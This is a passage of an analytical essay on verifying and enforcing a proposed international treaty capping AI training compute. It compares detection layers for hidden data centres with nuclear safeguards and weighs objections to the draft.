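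A country that cheats will do so where checks are weakest. Even perfect monitoring of registered clusters would accomplish little if a country could keep an unregistered one, so the system's reliability depends largely on the search for hidden sites.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four parts:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
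| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of its work | Today's chips are probably hackable and might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
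| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three technical layers still need years of work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. That is reasonable for a declared data centre, but inspectors have to find a hidden one before they can visit it.

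Layers are valuable because a violation must escape all of them. Suppose there are three, and each independently catches 40% of violations in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.4)^3 = 1 − 0.216 ≈ 78%

After two years they would have caught 95%. But layers often miss the same things. Suppose that a share *b* of violations is invisible to all three, while each still catches 40% of the total. Each must then catch 0.4 ÷ (1 − *b*) of the visible ones, and together they catch:

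(1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − 0.4 ÷ (1 − *b*))^3]

| Violations invisible to every layer | Caught within one year | Caught within two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 95% |
| 30% | 64% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |

With a shared blind spot of 30%, waiting longer hardly helps, because most of the violations still undetected are ones the layers can never detect. At 60%, all three layers catch the same violations, so two of them add nothing. A deliberate violator would escape detection more often than these averages suggest by choosing a violation in the blind spot.

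Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence share a weakness, since a small, carefully chosen team can defeat all three. They are also the methods governments could use soonest. Baker and colleagues point out that different methods can also reinforce one another. Someone who tampers with a chip's security features, for instance, needs helpers who might talk. The best combination would therefore mix methods that depend on people with methods that depend on hardware or purchase records.

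Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic, but they consider an easier case, in which projects use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They say that their methods may not work for smaller projects, and a violation of MIRI's 10^24 cap could use a few hundred chips. Their report supports the idea that two rival states could verify limits on frontier training, but it doesn't show that they could verify MIRI's cap.

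### The record of nuclear safeguards

The draft borrows much of its design from nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It has over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Rival governments have accepted intrusive monitoring of a valuable industry for decades.

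Not all states have accepted treaty limits on nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

Finding undeclared activity has also been difficult. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Information from governments helped the IAEA discover Iran's undeclared enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection over plutonium in North Korea. MIRI's draft accounts for this by giving American and Chinese intelligence agencies a formal role, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it learned.

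The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme continued after its facilities were detected. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues cite these attacks as precedents for their proposed enforcement clause, which permits sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. The attacks also show how a dispute over compliance can lead to war.

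Most people consider the nuclear treaty a partial success because it probably limited the number of nuclear states. The same record would be a failure by MIRI's standard, because the institute wants no one to build superintelligence even once. Chips are also harder to control than plutonium in some ways, because companies sell them by the million for ordinary business and an idle chip emits no radiation for a detector to pick up.

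A more modest AI treaty could follow the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because governments could not reliably detect them. The AI treaty might ban only training runs that need at least 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, since satellites can help find clusters of that size. It would be much easier to verify, but it would permit runs up to 30 times larger than MIRI's cap and leave far less margin before someone could train a dangerous model.

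### Objections and the proposers' replies

The draft depends on countries that might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose that members refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, while countries that joined could keep using AI under supervision. They add that sanctions, and ultimately force, would remain available.

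Denying chips is a credible threat to most countries, but force is much less credible against a nuclear-armed state. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a separate problem because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

Any fixed cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A task that takes 16 H100s would need fewer than six after one year and only one after two and a half, so governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The technical body could lower the limits, and in an emergency its director could do so immediately for up to 30 days. But continuing to lower a limit makes little sense when inspectors already struggle to enforce it.

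For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without this ban. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. The ban would be harder to verify than the cap, since a small group could develop a new method with ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

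Delay has already weakened the draft treaty. At three- to sixfold progress a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what took about 3 to 7 × 10^24 when Scher and colleagues published. They also assumed, as of August 2025, that existing models could not speed up AI research much, so inspectors could let companies keep running them. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic publishes figures on the share of its research done by AI.

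If the chips are kept, a government could openly break the treaty, expel the inspectors and start training at a site that was already built. The draft's dispute procedure would give it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but a data centre like Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Destroying the chips would remove this danger, perhaps for a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues rely instead on early detection and a willingness to act quickly, possibly before the formal procedure is complete.

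Companies and governments would object to foreign inspectors looking at their code, data and buildings. The draft would forbid inspectors to remove data and would allow less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites. Allowing those methods may be politically necessary, but it would weaken scrutiny where a state would be most likely to hide a project. Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that test a company's model and report only whether it complies. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, and most of it has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

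The treaty would also give the US and Chinese governments great power over a widely used technology. They could decide which research is legal, who gets chips and when to disable a data centre, and other members could advise but not outvote them. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That may persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it will arrive would be accepting a concentration of power to prevent one they don't expect.
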